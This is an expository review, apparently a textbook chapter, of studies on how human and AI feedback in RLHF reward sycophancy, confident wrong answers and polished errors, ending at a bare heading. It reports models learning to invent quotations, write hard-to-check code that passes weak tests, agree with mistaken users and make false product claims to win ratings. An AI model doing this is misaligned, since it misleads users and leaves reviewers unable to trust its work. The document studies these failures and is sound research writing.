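If two programs both seem to work, reviewers can only judge their style, and even experts disagree about style. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) showed 2,944 pairs of Python programs to 73 experts, who had a computer science degree and a background in software engineering. The programs in each pair solved the same task but differed in one respect: comments, division into functions, efficiency or readability. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other.

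Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if they had chosen points on the scale at random. Their ratings on comments differed by 1.93, almost as much as random ratings would. The experts were not necessarily careless, since one may always want more comments and another fewer. These differences in taste should largely cancel out in the reward, as careless slips do.

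Such ratings may have little to do with correctness. In one example from the study, two programs compute Fibonacci numbers in the same way, but one has few comments and the other has many. One expert strongly preferred the version with many comments, and the other two preferred the version with few. Both programs crash when asked for term 0, but the researchers had told the experts that both solved the task and had asked them only about style. The study doesn't show whether the experts would have noticed the bug if they had been looking for one.

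### Agreement in preference data

In the misconception experiment, the researchers made the endorsements as persuasive as they could. To find out what ordinary training data rewards, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowd-workers' choices. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. However, being truthful also helped, and no feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

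This analysis did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong, and agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction for HH-RLHF and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who compare two models side by side, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the validity of each user's claim and rated how far each reply agreed with it. In a validation test on 299 replies, the grader matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

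The table shows the agreement gap, which is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

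In HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the two replies in a pair most often agreed with the user to the same degree. When they differed, people chose the one that agreed more 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52.5% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, which had provided the earlier evidence of sycophancy, this preference was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Much of the apparent preference for agreement in that dataset may therefore be a reasonable preference for replies that confirm something true.

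The worrying results come from Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured agreement most when the moral claim was invalid. The gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowd-workers were told to choose as if they had written the requests. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. But the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, so the comparison cannot show whether the conjecture is true.

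A developer could have different people write the prompts and judge the replies. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether to separate these roles. Lambert notes that a separate judge would delay a conversation of several turns, because it has to continue in real time, usually from the reply that the judge chose.

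If most users in the data are right, reviewers will rightly reward agreement, but a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that developers check the balance of valid and invalid claims in the data before training.

### How to audit a reward model

To audit a reward model for bias toward surface features, researchers take a question with a known answer, write two versions of a response that differ in only one such feature, and compare their scores. Since the content is the same, any consistent difference in score must come from that feature.

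Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested confidence in this way. One version of a response begins "The answer is" and the other begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Applying both openings to a correct answer and an incorrect one gives four responses, which a good reward model should score in this order:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

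Here $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ an expression of uncertainty. It is reasonable to prefer a direct correct answer to a hesitant correct one. The comparison between a hesitant correct answer and a direct incorrect one matters more, because a reward model that favours confidence there will reward an error.

An audit of this kind cannot show whether the reward model learned a bias faithfully from reviewers or exaggerated a weak pattern in their choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to tell these apart. The paper uses pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as the amount of jargon, with human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature. It measures the reward model's skew, which is how often it prefers the version with more of the feature, and its miscalibration rate, which is how often its choice differs from that of most people. If a reward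 model prefers the version with more jargon in 80 of 100 pairs, and most people prefer it in only 50, the two must disagree on at least 30 pairs, and those disagreements are the reward model's errors. If most people also preferred the jargon in the same 80 pairs, the reward model would be reproducing their bias.

### Confidence and agreement in current reward models

Fein and colleagues audited five public reward models on questions from four benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Four of the models were close to the best available, and the fifth was older and based on DeBERTa, a small language model. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated confidently than when it included a note of uncertainty. When the correct answer was worded hesitantly and the wrong one directly, the models' accuracy in choosing the correct answer fell by an average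 of 22.6%. A policy that admits doubt would therefore receive less reward than one that guesses confidently.

To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only the questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest without a suggestion, so an inability to identify the correct option could not explain a wrong choice. The table shows how often each reward model then scored the user's suggestion highest.

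| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A perfect model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The DeBERTa model's scores are unstable as well as sycophantic, since it often stopped preferring the right answer even when the user suggested it. Shapira and colleagues had found that larger reward models were no less sycophantic, but here the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model switched to users' wrong answers much less often than the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Size is not the only factor, because the AllenAI model switched to wrong answers nearly twice as often as the Skywork-Llama model, though both started from Llama 3.1 8B. The difference is presumably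 due to their developers' choice of data and training method.

The bias towards confidence was fairly easy to reduce. Before a reward model scores a response, it represents the response as a list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for hesitant and direct responses. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$ that represents hesitancy. They removed this direction by replacing $h$ with $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$ before the model scored the response. After the correction, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they could answer and hesitant ones on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

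The same method did not work for agreement. Fein and colleagues could not reduce the reward models' agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. One would expect this if reward models learn to reward agreement from data in which agreeing is usually correct.

Where an answer appears can also affect its score. Moving the correct answer to a different place in a multiple-choice list changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the reward model. General-purpose language models, which many developers now use as judges in place of people, have the same weakness. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 of them to choose between pairs of programs and then swapped the order. Some, such as Qwen3-8B, always picked the same position. The most consistent, a small version of GPT-5, chose the same program in both orders in 63% of cases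 in the basic set-up. The researchers reviewed 20 pairs on which it disagreed with at least one expert and found that it sometimes chose an inefficient program because the code looked simpler.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. The correlation between style and reward averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A policy could gain reward by imitating a favoured style without giving a better answer.

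### Plain correct answers against polished wrong ones

Some benchmarks test directly whether good presentation can outweigh an error. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model scored a correct description at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the description wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a phrase about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong description raised its score to 4.66, above the correct one.

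RM-Bench repeats this kind of comparison with 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, usually written by the same model so that general writing style doesn't reveal which is correct. Unit tests confirm which programs are correct. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing each style of the correct response with each style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. Three are "easy" because the correct response has the richer style, three are "normal" because the styles match, and three are "hard" because the incorrect response has the richer style.

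In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Even a leading model chose correctly in only 46.6% of the hard comparisons, which is worse than chance. Its average over all comparisons was about 70%.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset and found a similar pattern. The model chose correctly in 87.6% of easy comparisons, 70.6% of normal ones and 42.4% of hard ones. Reviewers in the training data choose the more richly styled response somewhat more often, so style helps predict their choices, and a reward model can turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference.

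The researchers then estimated how each training example affected performance on the three levels, gave more weight to examples that helped with hard comparisons, and retrained the model. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose to 56.6%, but accuracy on easy ones fell to 73.6%. Accuracy on normal comparisons, where the responses match in style, hardly changed, at 69.1%. The model relied less on style but did not get better at recognising correct content.

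Careful selection of training data can do more to reduce style bias. Wang and colleagues report that the reward models most resistant to formatting and length bias, the Skywork models, came from a project that selected 26 million comparisons from 40 million. In Fein and colleagues' audit, some Skywork models had overcorrected and penalised longer answers even when those answers were right. The models also still sided with mistaken users 24–43% of the time. Lambert similarly notes that formatting habits are easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which reflects something in the reviewers themselves.

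### Why a minority of wrong preferences can matter

People and reward models choose the correct answer more often than not in most of these tests, and the main exceptions are tests designed to mislead them. How their errors affect training depends on whether the errors are scattered or concentrated on certain prompts.

Suppose a base policy answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time. If reviewers choose the wrong answer 30% of the time on every question, the correct answer still wins 70–30 on each one. A reward model that learns this will favour the correct answer on every question, and strong optimisation could make the policy right on all 100. But if reviewers always choose correctly on 70 questions and always wrongly on the other 30, the same training makes the policy right on 70 and wrong on 30. Average accuracy still rises from 50% to 70%, but on those 30 questions, a user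 who could once have got the right answer by asking again now gets the wrong one every time.

In practice, judging errors seem to be at least partly concentrated on certain kinds of answers. Crowd-workers did worse on harder misconceptions and overlooked more errors in answers that sounded authoritative. A reward model's errors always fall on the same answers, because it gives the same answer the same score every time.

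Training can also magnify a small preference that holds across many prompts. People chose the more agreeable reply in 59% of the untied pairs in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Suppose a base policy is equally likely to produce either of two replies that differ only in how much they agree with the user, and the reward model learns exactly this 59% preference. At an optimisation pressure of $\beta = 5$, the more agreeable reply's share rises from 50% to 86%. With Community Alignment's 52.5% preference, it rises only to 62%. The value of 5 is arbitrary, but at any given pressure, halving a bias in the data can greatly change the trained policy.

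Hard questions cause a further problem, because a policy produces few correct answers to them and many wrong ones. Suppose a correct answer beats any single wrong answer 70% of the time, or odds of 2.33 to 1. If the Bradley–Terry formula extends to choices among more than two answers, the chance of choosing the correct answer over nine wrong ones is $2.33 / (2.33 + 9)$, or about 21%. That is better than the 10% chance from random choice, but the chosen answer would still usually be wrong.

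Sharma and colleagues ran a more extreme version of this test. They told a model to defend each misconception, generated 4,096 responses, and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge, which picked a truthful response whenever there was one, ended up with a sycophantic response only about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic response above an available truthful one. The test was deliberately severe, because a model instructed to deceive will produce thousands of polished falsehoods and probably few good refutations. Even so, selecting with the Claude 2 reward model produced more truthful responses than selecting at random.

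## The experiment on misleading outputs and its failed replication

Sharma and colleagues selected the best of thousands of answers without changing the model that wrote them. In work presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, Wen and colleagues trained models by RLHF, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Their experiment tests the plausibility claim directly, because people decided whether the outputs looked right. But three researchers later found serious faults in the training set-up. When they fixed the faults in one part of the experiment, RLHF made the model much more accurate.

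### Tasks, models and rewards

One task was reading comprehension, with questions from QuALITY, a benchmark built on passages of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The other task was to write Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming exercises. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem.

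The researchers used two small open models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for the programs. They first trained Llama to imitate 531 good arguments and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate 2,148 good programs. Then they trained both with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

They trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model learned from verdicts that people gave, without a time limit, on arguments about QuALITY passages. The other learned from 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes.

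For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Reviewers in their pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated the reviewers with a rule that gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simple if many programs written by the model before RLHF passed it.

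During training, the reward came from tests about as weak as a reviewer's, and no person judged any program. The reward approximated reviewers' judgment well. It correlated with their later verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one reviewer's verdicts and another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with reviewers' verdicts at only 0.49, so their opinion of a program depended more on whether it handled simple input than on whether it was correct.

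### The reviewers

For the questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programs, they hired ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had started with 45 and 20 people, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model in a practice round.

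Reviewers of the question-answering model had three minutes and access to the full passage. Most people would need about fifteen minutes to read it all, so the reviewers could only look for the relevant parts. The programmers had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. The website blocked copying so that they couldn't paste a program into ChatGPT.

A correct verdict on a question paid \$3 and a wrong one \$1.50. The programmers could also say how sure they were. At full confidence, a correct verdict paid \$9 and a wrong one \$1. At 75% confidence, the payments were \$4 and \$2, and "unsure" always paid \$2. A reviewer who guessed at random could therefore expect \$5 by claiming full confidence and \$3 by claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability. This problem matters little for the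 main results, which use only the verdict, because reviewers still earned most by choosing the verdict they thought more likely.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Reviewers judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

### Approval and errors before and after training

Approval rose in all three training runs, but correctness barely changed. In the table, the error rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers misjudged.

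| | Questions, reward from graded arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programs, reward from two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

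These figures also give a rough idea of which outputs gained approval, because approving more wrong outputs raises the error rate, while approving more correct ones lowers it. If correctness did not change, reviewers approved about 14 more wrong programs in every 100 after training, and no more correct ones. With the reward from graded arguments, they approved about 11 more wrong answers in every 100 and 5 fewer correct ones. In the three-program example, the false positive rate also rose sharply, but the share of correct programs nearly doubled. In this experiment, reviewers were fooled more often with almost no gain in correctness.

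The error rate rose for most reviewers, so a few gullible ones could not have produced this result. It rose for 71% of reviewers with the reward from graded arguments, 76% with the Chatbot Arena reward, and nine of the ten programmers. The programming result is the least certain statistically, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The reviewers did not try less hard with the trained model. On the questions, they used their full three minutes for both the original and trained models. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

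### How the wrong outputs changed

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was more convincing afterwards. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about costs. After training, it gave what looked like quotations, with named economists and savings in billions of dollars. The reviewer agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes defended one option at the start and the other at the end, which made the mistake easy to notice.

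After RLHF, the incorrect programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that each do one job, and more complicated branching. In one example, the program written before RLHF did its main work in a short function called `check`, where a reviewer could easily find the error. The program written after RLHF put everything into nested loops, so the reviewer had to rely on tests. It passed all the tests the reviewer ran but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier program, which the reviewer had rejected, passed 58.3%.

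Another problem concerned winter tyres that wear out after a fixed number of days of use, whether those days are warm or cold. The trained model's program counted only the days below zero and divided that count by the number of days the tyres last, ignoring the order of warm and cold days. It passed all three of the reviewer's tests and 44.7% of the benchmark's. The earlier program failed the reviewer's first test and passed 34.2% of the benchmark's, so the more convincing program was also somewhat better here. Wen and colleagues give benchmark scores for four such pairs, and the trained model's program did better than the earlier one in two of them and worse in the other two.

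These examples complicate the argument that reviewers ignore edge cases. The programmers often began by looking for code that might read past the end of a list, a typical edge-case error, and they caught it in several programs the model wrote before RLHF. The programs it wrote after RLHF contained less of this code. Their remaining errors were in the logic, and to find them a reader had to follow the whole program or test it on harder input.

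Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that people's tests resemble the two simple tests in the reward, so programs that pass one set tend to pass the other. Neither explains why the programs became less readable. Readability didn't affect the reward, and nobody read the programs during training. Confusing a reader could not have raised the reward, so the loss of readability must have been a side effect of something else.

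### Training on true correctness

To check that the weak rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. The question-answering model earned a reward only for choosing the correct option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Reviewers then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose on both tasks, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the weaker rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, this was partly because the reward ignored the model's argument. The model chose better answers but defended them poorly, so reviewers often chose "unsure". The programmers became more confident, and their confidence better matched the programs' correctness.

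This is good evidence that what is rewarded matters, and that reinforcement learning does not automatically make errors more convincing. It is weaker evidence about human approval, because the programming comparison was between two tests and about 34.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained by RLHF. A detector that works on deliberately trained flaws may therefore miss errors that appear as a by-product of training.

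### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training gave the question-answering model little chance to learn to answer correctly. They had planned to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and began by re-running the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the original experiment, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

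But the replicators noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Wen and colleagues' model already answered B 88.5% of the time before RLHF. If the correct answers are evenly divided between A and B, a model that always answers B is right half the time, whatever the passage says. Once a model does this, its reward can increase only through changes to its argument.

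A likely cause was in the code, which cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 could process at most 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but not nearly this much. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o answered no for 86–88% of questions.

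That estimate relies on an AI model's judgement, although GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full passages. The standard was also strict, because the model had to judge whether the shortened passage settled the answer unambiguously. A model can sometimes guess better than chance from partial clues. Wen and colleagues' control run suggests this if it used the same shortened passages, since training on true correctness made the answers more accurate.

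Both reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the passage. They could distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and correct answers from wrong ones, only by how the argument sounded. Training a model against such a judge gives it an incentive to invent convincing evidence.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. Its main text describes the training as "a standard RLHF pipeline", but a table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. Most readers would still take the omission for shorthand, because the table also leaves the passage out of the inputs of the model being trained, which did see the beginning of it.

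### The corrected run and the ablation

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also told the policy to reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original policy had chosen first and argued afterwards. Their new prompts described an automatic check that marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the passage word for word.

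In the replication, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Reward also rose in the replication, so higher reward accompanied more accurate answers.

Accuracy rose from 36% to 70% over the course of training. Guessing between two options would score 50%, so the model probably started lower because it failed to finish some answers or to put them in the right format. Some of the gain would then come from learning the format, but the final accuracy is still well above chance.

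The corrected run changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance. The passages therefore account for most of the improvement in the corrected run, as one would expect in a reading test.

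However, accuracy did not fall during the ablation run either. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy, so by their definition it had already disappeared before they restored the passages. This contradicts their claim elsewhere that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. Either the newer model or the new prompts removed the fall in accuracy, and they did not test which. They respond, fairly, that a result which disappears after such modest changes is fragile anyway.

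The definition is also narrower than the original hypothesis. Wen and colleagues predicted that approval would rise out of proportion to correctness, which can happen when correctness stays flat. If the arguments in the ablation run became more persuasive while accuracy stayed near chance, people might have been fooled just as often as before, but nobody showed them the arguments.

Chandna and colleagues had a small academic budget, and each run took about three days on eight Nvidia A100 chips, so they tested only one of the three training runs and could not do the further ablation. They expect the reward from graded arguments to have the same problem, because that reward model was never given the passages either.

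### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Chandna and colleagues posted their critique on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, together with a reply from the original researchers. Wen and colleagues call their experiment a model organism, meaning a system built with a known flaw to study its effects. They write that they intended the reward to be flawed but did not intend the model to deceive people. They never instructed it to mislead or trained it on misleading examples. They argue that an exploitable reward does not make the exploitation intentional, since every reward model trained on human preferences can be exploited.

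They also defend the set-up as realistic. People with little time cannot check a long article, so a reward model that isn't given the article imitates them. Shortened inputs are common in popular training software. The largest companies can afford to train on long texts, but many others cannot.

The comparison with hurried reviewers has some merit, because annotators who grade a summary without opening the document have no more information than this reward model had. But the reviewers in the experiment had the passage, and three minutes is enough to look up a quotation. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier research that inspired the design also lacked the full text but had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

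The reply is less convincing about the policy. A reviewer's lack of time is no reason to hide the passage from the model that has to answer the question. A company training an assistant to answer questions about documents would want it to read them. The original paper also contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with experiments that induce bad behaviour through unusual training, so whatever the researchers intended, readers had little reason to think of the experiment as a model organism.

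### What remains of the result

Chandna and colleagues consider it clear in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and think this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment measures how strong the incentive is in ordinary training on annotator feedback, and believe that flaws in the experiment greatly inflated the effect.

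The human measurements are still valid. Reviewers who could read the passage approved 65–70% of the model's wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41–47% before. So a model trained to satisfy a judge who cannot check its evidence can also become better at misleading people who can, at least when they are in a hurry. This is a danger wherever reviewers grade work without looking at its sources. But the result does not show that RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

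The corrected run shows that RLHF can greatly improve accuracy on this task, but not whether the remaining wrong answers became easier or harder to catch. Even if they became harder to catch, users might be better off. If the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original run, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, reviewers would have approved about 20 wrong answers for every 100 answers reviewed, compared with 24 before training. Only a new human study could show whether the false positive rate rises this much, or at all, with a model given the information it needs.

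The programming result is more credible because its faults were milder. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why the code became less readable. They did not re-run the programming experiment, but write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

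The effect was also large. Chandna and colleagues tested the programming model from before RLHF and found that about 35% of its programs were correct, so someone who rejected every program without reading it would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The reviewers did slightly better than this before RLHF, with an error rate of 31.3%, and considerably worse afterwards, with 45.7%.

But the programming result is better evidence about weak tests than about human approval. Reviewers who grade programs during training might mark down code they cannot follow, but the two tests could not. Training on automatic tests with the same gaps could produce the same convincing errors without any human reviewers, and this risk also applies to the test-based rewards used to train current coding models. Training made the programs' failures harder for reviewers to find, but correctness did not fall, so the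 experiment does not show that training made programs fail on edge cases more often.

### Later experiments

No published study appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment with the faults corrected. The closest later work uses an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller Gemini model read each problem and solution and judged whether the final answer was correct, and its verdict was the reward. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used the correct answers only to measure the results.

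Accuracy rose from slightly below 67% to a peak of 72.6%, then declined with further training while the reward kept rising, because the policy found more and more wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A developer without the correct answers could not have known when to stop training. This reward hacking occurred even though both models could see the whole problem, so it was enough for the judge to be weaker than the policy. The rise and later fall in accuracy also match the theory for a judge who slightly prefers subtly wrong work to correct work.

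Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic, which was the same policy rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and no longer declined as training continued. A run rewarded for matching the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit because in preliminary runs it learned to win almost every time by writing at length. The judge in these experiments was a fixed AI model, and people might have noticed a repeated trick that it kept accepting.

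*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also reports invented evidence, in a different setting. Its models earned reward only for changing what a listener believed, and fabrication was among the behaviours that followed. The paper attributes some of it to deception and some to hallucination, where a model produces a falsehood with no sign that it represents it as false. The models behaved better and were more persuasive when the researchers also rewarded acceptable methods of persuasion, gave explicit guidance on strategy and started from a better-prepared model.

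## Experiments that train on user satisfaction

The reviewers hired by Wen and colleagues judged whether an output was correct. People who use a product usually report whether they are satisfied instead, often before they have acted on the answer. Since 2024, several research groups have used satisfaction as the reward, mostly with simulated users and in one case with real ones.

### A simulated shop

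*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) uses an artificial online shop to test whether the timing of a customer's feedback affects what a chatbot learns. Each scenario offers three versions of one product, such as a television. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some scenarios also wants the lowest price. The chatbot sees a table of eight features for each product, with some entries marked "not specified". The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask the chatbot about everything else.

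The researchers use the table to score every purchase. A customer who buys nothing gets a true utility of 0, and one whose purchase fails the requirement gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one scenario, two televisions have 8K resolution and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

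A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It read conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the shop whose service it found more satisfactory. In one version, the researchers didn't tell it how the purchase had turned out before it chose. In the other, which they call hindsight feedback, they first told it whether the product met the requirement. For each type of shop, the researchers used 10,000 choices to train chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after training with PPO.

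| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3-8B, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

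The chatbots earned their high ratings largely by making false claims. The third television in the scenario above cost \$1,010, and the table did not specify its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended it as the cheapest 8K set, while one trained on hindsight feedback recommended the set at \$1,438. The rating form reserved the top score for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", but this did not prevent false claims, because customers who could not see the table had no way to judge accuracy.

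### Why the time of the rating matters

Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two ways of valuing a conversation. In simplified notation, they are

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s, z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

where $s$ is the true state of the world, such as which features a television has, and $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s, z)$ is how well things then go for the customer. The customer's own beliefs about the world are $b(\cdot \mid z)$, and $P$ is an estimate of the world that ignores what the chatbot said.

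The chatbot's words change $z$. A false claim raises an early rating by making the customer expect a good result. When the customer rates after the outcome, the chatbot's words affect the score only through what the customer does next, and a false claim leads to a bad purchase. This also explains why the chatbot's own small model worked nearly as well as the 70B model for simulating outcomes. The small model makes more mistakes, but the chatbot cannot influence them by what it tells the customer.

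The researchers also prove a limit on how much a late rating can miss. If evaluators see $N$ further steps of the outcome, the utility difference they observe between two policies is within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

of the true difference. Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the limit shrinks because the formula discounts the future, so it offers little comfort about a serious fault that appears late.

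Even a rating given later reflects only what the customer has found out. In another scenario, the customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at \$950 and one at \$770. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said only the \$950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so nothing about the purchase revealed that the customer had overpaid by \$180. The researchers present this as a way their method fails when customers learn only about the product they bought.

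A calculation with invented figures shows how user ratings can favor a false promise when users are unlikely to discover it. Suppose a user gives 5 points to a coding assistant that promises its program handles every input, 3 points to one that admits a limitation, and 1 point if the user discovers that the promise is false. If the user discovers a false promise with probability $q$ before rating, it averages $5 - 4q$ points, which is more than the honest assistant gets whenever $q$ is below one half. Suppose the program fails on one input in 100. A user who tries ten inputs before rating has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, so the false promise still averages about 4.6 points. The user would have to try 69 inputs before the average fell to 3.

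### What people thought before and after

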